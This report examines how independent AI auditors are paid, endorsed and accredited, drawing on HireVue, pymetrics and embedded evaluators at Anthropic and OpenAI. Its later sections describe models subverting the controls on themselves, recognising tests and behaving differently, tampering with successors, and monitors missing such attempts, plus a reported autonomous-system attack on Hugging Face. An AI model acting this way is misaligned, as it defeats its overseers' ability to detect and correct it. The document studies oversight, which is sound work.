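In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the trial's first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it had room for. AI has far fewer qualified auditors. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) reported both a shortage of evaluators and a fear that auditors would become captured by the companies that hired them. A shortage might help independence, because an examiner in demand can afford to lose a client. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect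 their reputations. But Andersen collapsed even though it was one of only five giant accounting firms.

Many AI evaluators refuse fees from developers. That removes one incentive, but the evaluators still need future access, which is also part of G in the formula. A developer can withhold access without giving a reason, and a pooled fund would not replace that access.

Assessors vary a lot in how much they depend on the companies they examine. A commenter on Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* compared an assessor to someone whose sibling would stop confiding in them if they ever told their parents. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that the tension was concerning but replied that Redwood would survive losing its official relationships with developers. An organisation whose main work is testing unreleased models probably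 would not.

Buck also discusses whether an assessor should give low scores to companies that refuse access. Doing so discourages secrecy but can make the scores less believable. When the project AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly for security because Google had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the rating less credible.

A law or code can make evaluators' access depend less on a developer's goodwill. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. An evaluator can criticise a developer more freely when the developer has to give someone access, though this helps less if the developer can choose a different evaluator next time.

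The fall in Gujarat's pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. A more honest AI audit will change a developer's behaviour only if customers, insurers or a government respond when the developer fails it.

### Other ways to choose and pay examiners

Developers have reasons to choose their own examiners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members bring in outside assessors at "the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer knows when a model is ready to test and which risks call for a specialist. But choosing the time and depth of an examination also gives the developer a good way to influence the result, so most alternatives take some of that choice away.

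| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers together | Developers may influence the fund or stop contributing |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Careless developers can stay out |
| Compulsory public assignment | A government body | The developer or taxpayers | Few suitable examiners, and political pressure |
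| Insurer-paid audit | The insurer | The insurer, through premiums | The insurer cares mainly about losses it covers |
| Philanthropy | Often the examiners themselves | Donors | Unreliable money, and donors' own interests |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no single developer could dismiss one. An independent nonprofit would run it, partly because competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems.

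The developers would still supply the money as a group, and might all prefer lenient assessors. A large contributor could also threaten to leave. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, which would give the industry a role from the start. They also propose rotating assessors, which limits familiarity between assessors and developers but loses expertise, a serious drawback when it takes months to understand how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor first has to learn a client's business.

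**A federal clearinghouse.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes adding accreditation and government oversight to the pooled fund. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, finance them through an opt-in fee on industry, and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning them. The last two roles resemble two of Gujarat's four changes, central payment and random assignment. But a developer that expects a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse, an option the Gujarat factories did not have with their assigned auditors. Customers or regulators would therefore have to treat a missing audit as a bad sign.

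The proposal by Garcia and Siegel Singh is also vulnerable to a problem they raise themselves. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence, and they present oversight of private auditors as a way for government to keep a role. But a president who can influence an agency could presumably also influence one that assigns auditors. Recent changes at the board that oversees US financial auditors give some reason for concern. According to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026), the Trump administration gave the board new leadership in February, and the board is now resetting its priorities.

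A law could require every large developer to accept an examiner assigned by a public body. Developers could not opt out, and of the options this comes closest to the Gujarat system. It would also need enough examiners to choose from. Suppose eight groups can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but three have sold advice to the developer and two others employ its recent staff. Only three remain for random assignment, and the developer will soon know all of them. Governments could enlarge the pool first. NTIA favoured federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming, including help with access and money for education.

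An insurer that will pay for a disaster has a reason to hire a strict examiner, because it wants to know how likely the disaster is. The accounting experiment and research on credit ratings give this idea some support. In the experiment, auditors who imagined working for an investor approved fewer accounts. On credit ratings, Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison between an agency that borrowers pay and one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

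Insurance also has an encouraging history. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which was the start of today's TÜV inspection companies. But each boiler explosion is a separate event, whereas Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks may be systemic and global, which makes them hard to insure. They also note that insurers' incentives depend on clear liability laws. An insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million also has little financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one, and no reason to look for harms that nobody can sue over.

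**Philanthropy.** Grants let examiners refuse developers' money and study questions that no customer will pay for, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too small and unpredictable to support the whole field. An evaluator whose donors think AI could cause a catastrophe may also find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has put a lot of money into work on AI risk.

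Some donors have also invested in the companies being examined. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Both are among the largest donors to AI safety work. A donor with shares in one developer could gain from a gentle report on it or a harsh one on a rival. That doesn't show that either man has influenced a report, and a grant with no conditions leaves evaluators more freedom than a contract with the developer. But readers who see "no industry funding" on a report may still need to know who gave the money and what they own.

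Any of these arrangements could include re-checks, and so could audits that developers pay for themselves. A second team, which would need to be independent of the first, could repeat a random fifth of the tests without telling the first team in advance which ones, and publish any differences. Developers would have to give both teams access. Re-checks would make it much riskier to invent measurements or take them carelessly, but they would not catch sincere bias in a judgement about whether a system is safe.

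## Endorsement: whose approval adds credibility

Readers who can't check an audit themselves often look at who approves of it. The examined company may praise the auditor, an official body may vouch for the auditor's competence, or the auditor may be famous. Any of these can justify more trust in a report, but readers often draw conclusions from them that don't follow.

### Four kinds of approval

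If the chatbot developer publicly welcomes an outside firm's report as "rigorous and fair", this shows that the developer finds the report acceptable. It is only weak evidence that the report is right, because companies rarely advertise reports they dislike. The endorsement would be stronger evidence if the report were damaging, since a company has little reason to confirm an embarrassing finding unless it is true. Praise for the firm itself is equally hard to interpret, because the developer may admire the firm's skill or just find it easy to deal with.

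Readers may also think an examiner is recommending a product. A hospital that sees "audited by" beside a firm's logo may conclude that the firm considers the chatbot safe for patients. But if the firm checked only whether a release committee followed a code, its report is evidence only of whether the committee did so, and the firm has expressed no view on patient safety.

Accreditation or licensing by an authority is evidence that an examiner had suitable staff and procedures at the time of the check. It is a reason to expect better work from that examiner in general, but the authority has usually not read the particular report a buyer is relying on.

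Well-known people can endorse an audit by signing its report, praising it or joining an advisory board. Their endorsement adds some credibility because they have reputations to lose, but how much it adds depends on what they did. Someone who ran the tests can vouch for far more than someone who attended two meetings. The paper by Brundage and colleagues lists authors from more than 20 organisations, but according to a note on its title page, authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by anyone's employer.

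Some announcements make it hard to tell a review from an endorsement. In March 2022 HireVue, which sells software for interviewing and scoring job applicants, published a statement explaining how its AI works. The press release, listed in Best Practice AI's *Press releases and media coverage* (2022), says that the UK's data protection regulator had "reviewed" the statement. A regulator's name carries authority, but reviewing an explanation of a product is different from approving the product.

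### Reports that nobody commissioned

An unaffiliated report should state that nobody commissioned or approved it. Otherwise readers may assume that the developer gave the author access, corrected the facts or accepted the conclusions. The statement might read: "Nobody commissioned or paid for this report. The developer did not take part in it, see it before publication or approve it. It relies on public documents." If the author sent the developer a draft, the statement should say so and describe what changed as a result.

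Authors may also need to make clear that they are not speaking for their employers. Farley and Lansang, for example, state that their article on AI auditing gives only their personal views, not those of any company or institution.

Readers who are told that nobody approved an evaluation know what kind of evidence to expect and know not to count the company's silence as agreement. But the statement isn't an admission of weakness or proof of honesty, because it has no effect on whether the evaluation is correct. If a developer left a number out of its safety report, the number is missing whether or not the developer approved of the evaluation that pointed this out. An author whom nobody paid can still misread a table.

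### HireVue and the word "representative"

In 2020 HireVue commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA's founder, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a sceptical book about algorithms. A sceptic's approval adds more credibility than an enthusiast's, and press coverage such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) introduced the firm by mentioning O'Neil's book.

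ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, including students. The software scored video interviews and games for eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranked the applicants. The highest-ranked went on to in-person interviews, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system could fail.

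The audit did some good. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech or were inaudible. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, which closed the gap.

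ORCAA was also open about the limits of its work, which it called "not a comprehensive audit." It left out custom assessments, which predict results such as a candidate's future sales, and described the chosen use as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would give, but a match doesn't show that high scorers do the job well. It also relied on HireVue's account of which fixes the company had made.

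HireVue (2021) announced the results that January, quoting ORCAA as concluding that HireVue "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA's sentence begins with "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones it had examined. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name, so the sentence seems to cover everything the company sells. The announcement also mentioned early-career candidates, but called them "a representative use case".

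Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, in an article reposted by Low (2021), accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit with a partial quotation and misleading phrasing. In The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), HireVue said it had worked with ORCAA to choose a representative case that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, since ORCAA wrote only "not necessarily". But anyone who read the announcement alone would have thought ORCAA had vouched for it. HireVue offered the full eight pages to the public, although VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that readers had to sign a legal agreement first.

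ORCAA made the confusion worse. It closes its report by saying that the voluntary audit is to HireVue's credit and is evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness and bias". That is a judgement about the company's character, which ORCAA had not set out to examine. ORCAA later displayed on its website a passage in which Fortune said that HireVue "seems sincere" and called it an example for other businesses. HireVue also promised in its announcement that the two companies would keep collaborating on improvements to HireVue's products, so ORCAA would be reviewing its own advice if it audited those products again.

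In a second audit of HireVue, psychologist Richard Landers examined whether its assessments were valid and relevant to the job. ORCAA's earlier audit had largely not covered those questions. HireVue says that Landers read nearly 1,000 pages of documents and found that the company generally met or exceeded industry standards.

### pymetrics: a better contract and a narrow question

pymetrics sold software that screened job applicants by having them play online games. It claimed that all its models passed the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment guidelines. Under this rule, the selection rate for each racial or gender group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. In 2020 it paid researchers at Northeastern University to check the claim. Their report, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, sets out terms that were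 unusually good for the time:

- pymetrics paid through a grant to the university, and paid in full before it saw the findings.
- The researchers could publish their results, good or bad, but not the company's code, data or internal manuals.
- They gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it publicly.
- They didn't tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run.
- They put the contract, the nondisclosure agreement and the budget online.

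The researchers also agreed not to question the four-fifths rule itself, or the racial and gender categories that pymetrics used. They read the code and confirmed that it applied the rule. Then they tried and failed to use rigged data to produce a biased model that the company's checks would miss. But they found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing a model without testing it. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the researchers considered reasonable.

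The auditors concluded that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to several limits. They had not examined whether the games measured anything useful for a job, any models pymetrics had customised for clients, or its yearly checks on how models in use treated real applicants.

The team then wrote a conference paper with the company, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues). Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, including the chief executive, Frida Polli. According to a footnote, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

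Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, objected that pymetrics had funded the audit, influenced its scope and had staff named as authors on the audit paper. They also noted that pymetrics went on to advertise its product as "independently audited". In their view, nobody would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company.

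Nobody can test that last claim, and it applies better to the paper than to the audit, because the contract let the researchers publish a damaging report on their own, whereas the joint paper needed the company's agreement. Still, the criticism of the authorship is hard to answer, because an auditor who shares a byline with the client's chief executive looks like a partner, and the footnote can't fully correct that impression. The researchers had worked hard to keep their distance from pymetrics during the audit, but writing the paper together afterwards made them look somewhat less independent.

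Five years later, a much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), showed how much the narrow scope mattered. It analysed about 4 million applications that pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. Overall, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths threshold. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% fell below the threshold by more than chance would explain.

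Totals can hide such gaps. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, a model recommends 60 white and 42 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. For the second, it recommends 50 white and 55 Black applicants. Across both jobs, it recommends 110 white and 97 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.88, which doesn't show the failure in the first job.

The findings of the new study and the Northeastern audit can both be true. The auditors confirmed that pymetrics tested its models before release on a group of past players, which it had assembled with equal numbers from each demographic group. The people who apply for a particular job may differ from that group, and an applicant would care more about the new study's finding, which the audit left out.

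### How a narrow report becomes general approval

The qualifications in these reports disappeared gradually, without anyone having to lie. ORCAA's report stated its limits on the first page, but HireVue's announcement dropped most of them. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) repeated the warning that the audit was not comprehensive, but also called the result a pass, which ORCAA had not. Polli, quoted in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, described the Northeastern audit as a check that the company's tests had no disparate impact by race or gender, and the quotation includes none of the audit's limits.

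Buyers then make assumptions about what they haven't been told. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told HR Dive that when people read that a product has been audited, "you tend to take that finding at face value".

Auditors can make selective quotation harder by putting the most important limit in the sentence people are most likely to quote. Someone quoting "pymetrics passed this audit, subject to the qualifications below" can easily drop the second half. A safer version would be: "In summer 2020 pymetrics' standard code tested new models against the four-fifths rule before release; we did not check results for real applicants." It is clumsy, but a marketing department would have to cut it visibly to make it sound like general approval. Auditors should also leave out compliments about the client's sincerity.

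Brundage and colleagues want every report to list what the auditor excluded and why, including anything the company refused to show. When the full report is confidential, they suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor confirm that it is fair. This would have let ORCAA object to the word "representative" if it disagreed with it.

The contract can also cover publicity. It could let the company use the auditor's name only beside an agreed summary, ban the auditor's logo from pages about other products, and set a date after which the company must stop citing the result. The auditor also needs the right to correct the company in public, because a private complaint won't reach the people who read the advertisement. These rules can't bind journalists, and an auditor that hopes for more work from the company may not enforce them.

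### How accreditation works

In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators*, Shea Brown of BABL AI says that clients have no outward sign of whether an audit firm can do the work, and that accreditation is the first thing to build. Fathom, which promotes independent assurance of AI, reports that large companies currently call one of a handful of recognised names.

In older fields, such as product testing and the certification of management systems, accreditation usually works like this:

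1. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, oversees the firms that test, inspect and certify. Accreditors from other countries periodically assess it in turn.
2. A firm applies for accreditation in a defined type of work, such as certifying information security systems.
3. The accreditor's assessors read the firm's procedures, check its staff's qualifications and its handling of conflicts of interest, examine past files and watch the firm carry out an audit.
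4. If the firm meets the standard, the accreditor recognises it for that type of work only.
5. The accreditor comes back at regular intervals and looks into complaints. It can demand corrections, suspend the firm, narrow the range of work it recognises or withdraw recognition altogether.

An audit firm that loses accreditation can no longer use the accreditor's mark, but it can often stay in business unless a law or its customers require an accredited auditor. Withdrawal is therefore a weak threat where demand for accreditation is low. Audit firms also generally pay the accreditor's fees, which gives accreditors the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit.

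Parts of this system already extend to AI. ISO/IEC 42006, for instance, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader programme for auditors of leading AI companies. Individuals would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn specialist credentials in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would qualify through their credentialed staff and their quality controls. People without credentials could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let academics gain experience.

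### An overseer for AI auditors

Accreditors mostly judge whether a firm is capable of good work. The board that oversees US financial auditors also inspects individual audits and penalizes auditors for bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI. It would write standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and inspect their work. It could also revoke their accreditation, and fine them or refer them for enforcement after serious violations. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and have them repeat it. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, Deborah Raji similarly wants an independent board to certify auditors and set audit standards, alongside a national incident-reporting system that would help decide what to audit first.

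The overseer could fall under the influence of a government, the AI industry or the auditors. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that it have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that more than one government have a say in appointing and removing board members. They acknowledge that the necessary laws may take time to pass. Until then, they want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

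An overseer of auditors would have no direct power over a press release like HireVue's, because the audited company wrote it. But the overseer could require auditors to put publicity rules in every contract, so that no auditor would lose business by asking for them.

### Would early accreditation lock in the wrong things?

An accreditor needs standards for judging auditors, but AI auditing has few settled methods. An accreditor that started now would probably borrow its standards from the firms already doing audits, and those firms would also be the ones with staff to spare for its committees. Small groups might lack the resources for the paperwork. The Northeastern team, academics who audited algorithms as research, might not have qualified.

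Weak methods could then gain official backing. If an accreditor in 2021 had taken the pymetrics audit as its model, auditors might have spent years checking companies' tests before release and never looking at real applicants job by job. Brundage and colleagues warn that standards can take years to update while AI changes within months, and that companies may learn to satisfy a measure without becoming safer. They propose fixing the goals of an audit and leaving the methods flexible, but flexible rules make it easier for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

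Waiting also carries a risk, because firms set standards through their work whether or not anyone accredits them. In NYU Tandon's *Workplace AI vendors, employers rush to set bias auditing bar*, the researcher Mona Sloane describes a race to set the standard for hiring audits "by way of doing it". Fathom warns that the largest incumbents may define the field by default if the profession doesn't organise.

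The objection is much stronger for technical methods than for professional conduct. An accreditor can check whether an auditor discloses its conflicts, keeps proper records, states what it left out and corrects misleading publicity, even without a mature science of AI testing. It could begin with those requirements and approve technical methods only for short periods. It would have to state clearly what it had checked, or buyers would take a certificate of good conduct as proof that the auditor knows how to test AI systems.

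## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and use some of their internal systems. There was no established way to accredit these "embedded evaluators". When Anthropic chose Accenture in September, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. The companies and evaluators therefore had to negotiate their own terms, which differ a great deal.

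### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model long before releasing it, and that a model with unintended aims could do damage inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

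Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the pledge, he cited the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

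### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR access to its internal tools and systems. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes this access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). But Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports.

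A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two evaluators that have described their OpenAI pilots in most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
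|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
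| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning they write out before answering. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

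Neither METR nor Transluce charges a fee for this work. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing and providing equipment and desks. METR still needs Anthropic's permission to continue, and Transluce needs OpenAI's.

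OpenAI's four evaluators also have quite different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three functions for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Transluce will mainly do the first by reviewing OpenAI's tests, although it can also run some of its own. METR will do more of the second. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run.

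Goodfire's job is closest to the third. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says its own researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's assessments and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent opinion on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

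### Redactions, delays and what employees say

All three evaluators in the table can write unfavourable conclusions, but they may have to leave out the reasons. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own restrictions "meta-transparency". This arrangement is much better than the nondisclosure agreements that early testers of GPT-4 signed. Readers who know that something is missing can lower their confidence, although they must guess by how much.

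Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is more serious, because the dangers of internal use were one of Apollo's main reasons for wanting evaluators inside the company. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, it cannot publish that result. It can report what it learns about released models, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

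Publication may also take longer than the evaluators would like. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit. The researchers who audited pymetrics gave it 30 days to fix problems before discussing them. A delay is harder to justify if the finding is that a committee ignored its own rules, since nobody outside can exploit that, and the company might release a new model while readers wait.

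The rules about conversations with employees are the most unusual part of Apollo's terms. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Without the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

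Apollo's terms let the company decide whether some of the testimony about it can appear. A rule like this makes sense because employees can be mistaken and one person's account of a confidential project is weak evidence. Auditors also routinely ask companies to confirm things in writing, but an auditor working under ISAE 3000 does so to add to other evidence and doesn't need the company's agreement before using what an employee said.

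Employees must also be on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, values interviews because staff "tell you what you're missing." Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other.

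OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. The four organisations may well learn things no outsider has known, but the terms fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the programme and OpenAI's choice of evaluators, agrees that they do.

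### Five conditions from the evaluators

On 18 September, the same day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 people signed an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, all of whom signed in a personal capacity. Some signatories therefore work for organisations that were about to negotiate such terms.

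| What the signatories want | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, declared conflicts, no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on findings | Mostly met | Partly met: the evaluators write their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, free to report where they disagree with each other or with staff | Partly met: Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio, which studies biological risks | Mostly met: four organisations, with different tasks |
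| Openness about methods, findings, access and terms, unfiltered contact with the board, and redactions only for a few critical interests | Partly met: METR can publish without a veto, but Anthropic has redacted important evidence | Partly met: the evaluators can describe their terms, but OpenAI can redact non-public information more broadly |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Doubtful: Anthropic can end the arrangement | Doubtful: OpenAI controls further access |
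| Access equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Nearly met | Not met |

METR does better on the first condition than Accenture, Anthropic's other partner. Accenture is a major user of Anthropic's products, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on other significant business. Accenture and Anthropic also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The letter makes no exception for large firms, though Anthropic could argue, perhaps correctly, that hardly anyone else could supply evaluators on that scale.

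The third condition allows redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" is broader, since it covers almost anything embarrassing inside the company. Transluce's terms for contacting the board are better. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

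It is difficult to write protection from retaliation into a contract, because a company can punish an evaluator simply by not inviting it back. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin in early December, and it hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, but the two have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be finishing its first report while negotiating for the second, which would give it a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI. A longer initial agreement that guaranteed access whatever the findings would have avoided this problem.

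### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot with OpenAI concerns "subversion", which means a model trying to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Before Apollo can assess whether OpenAI's models are safe in this respect, someone has to define "safe" through statements that evidence could contradict. OpenAI's announcement lists the four statements the pilot uses.

1. Training did not reward subversion.
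2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

The claims support one another, and the third depends most on the fourth. Suppose a model has made five attempts at subversion during internal use. If monitoring has a 50% chance of catching each attempt, it will miss all five 3% of the time. If it has a 10% chance of catching each one, it will miss all five 59% of the time. These figures assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely. A weakness that hides one attempt will probably hide similar ones, so the true chance of missing all five is probably higher. A clean record is therefore reassuring only if Apollo also has good evidence for the fourth claim.

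The second claim is similarly weak on its own, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over. The training data might show whether training encouraged this behaviour. Apollo will have access to selected training data, test results, records of changes to the training, and versions of the model saved at different stages. It can therefore investigate the causes of the model's behaviour, which nobody could do through the public product.

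Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. This is a good design because readers can see which claims Apollo supports, instead of getting a single verdict on safety. If Apollo supports the first two claims but cannot assess the third, the report would not show that OpenAI's internal use has been free of incidents.

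Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress-testing the training OpenAI uses to prevent models from scheming. That experience should help Apollo know where to look for problems. It also creates a mild self-review threat, because Apollo may have to judge training methods that its earlier work helped to shape.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before October. In May METR (2026) published its review of the part of the February report on catastrophic risk from models automating research. METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and published both versions with an account of the differences. Helping a company improve a report brings the reviewer close to giving advice, but readers could at least see what METR thought before the changes.

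METR published two more documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's progress.

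The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use. Eleven weeks is a long time for outside testing, as some evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. But about nine of those weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The report is therefore only a partial test of what the new arrangement can produce.

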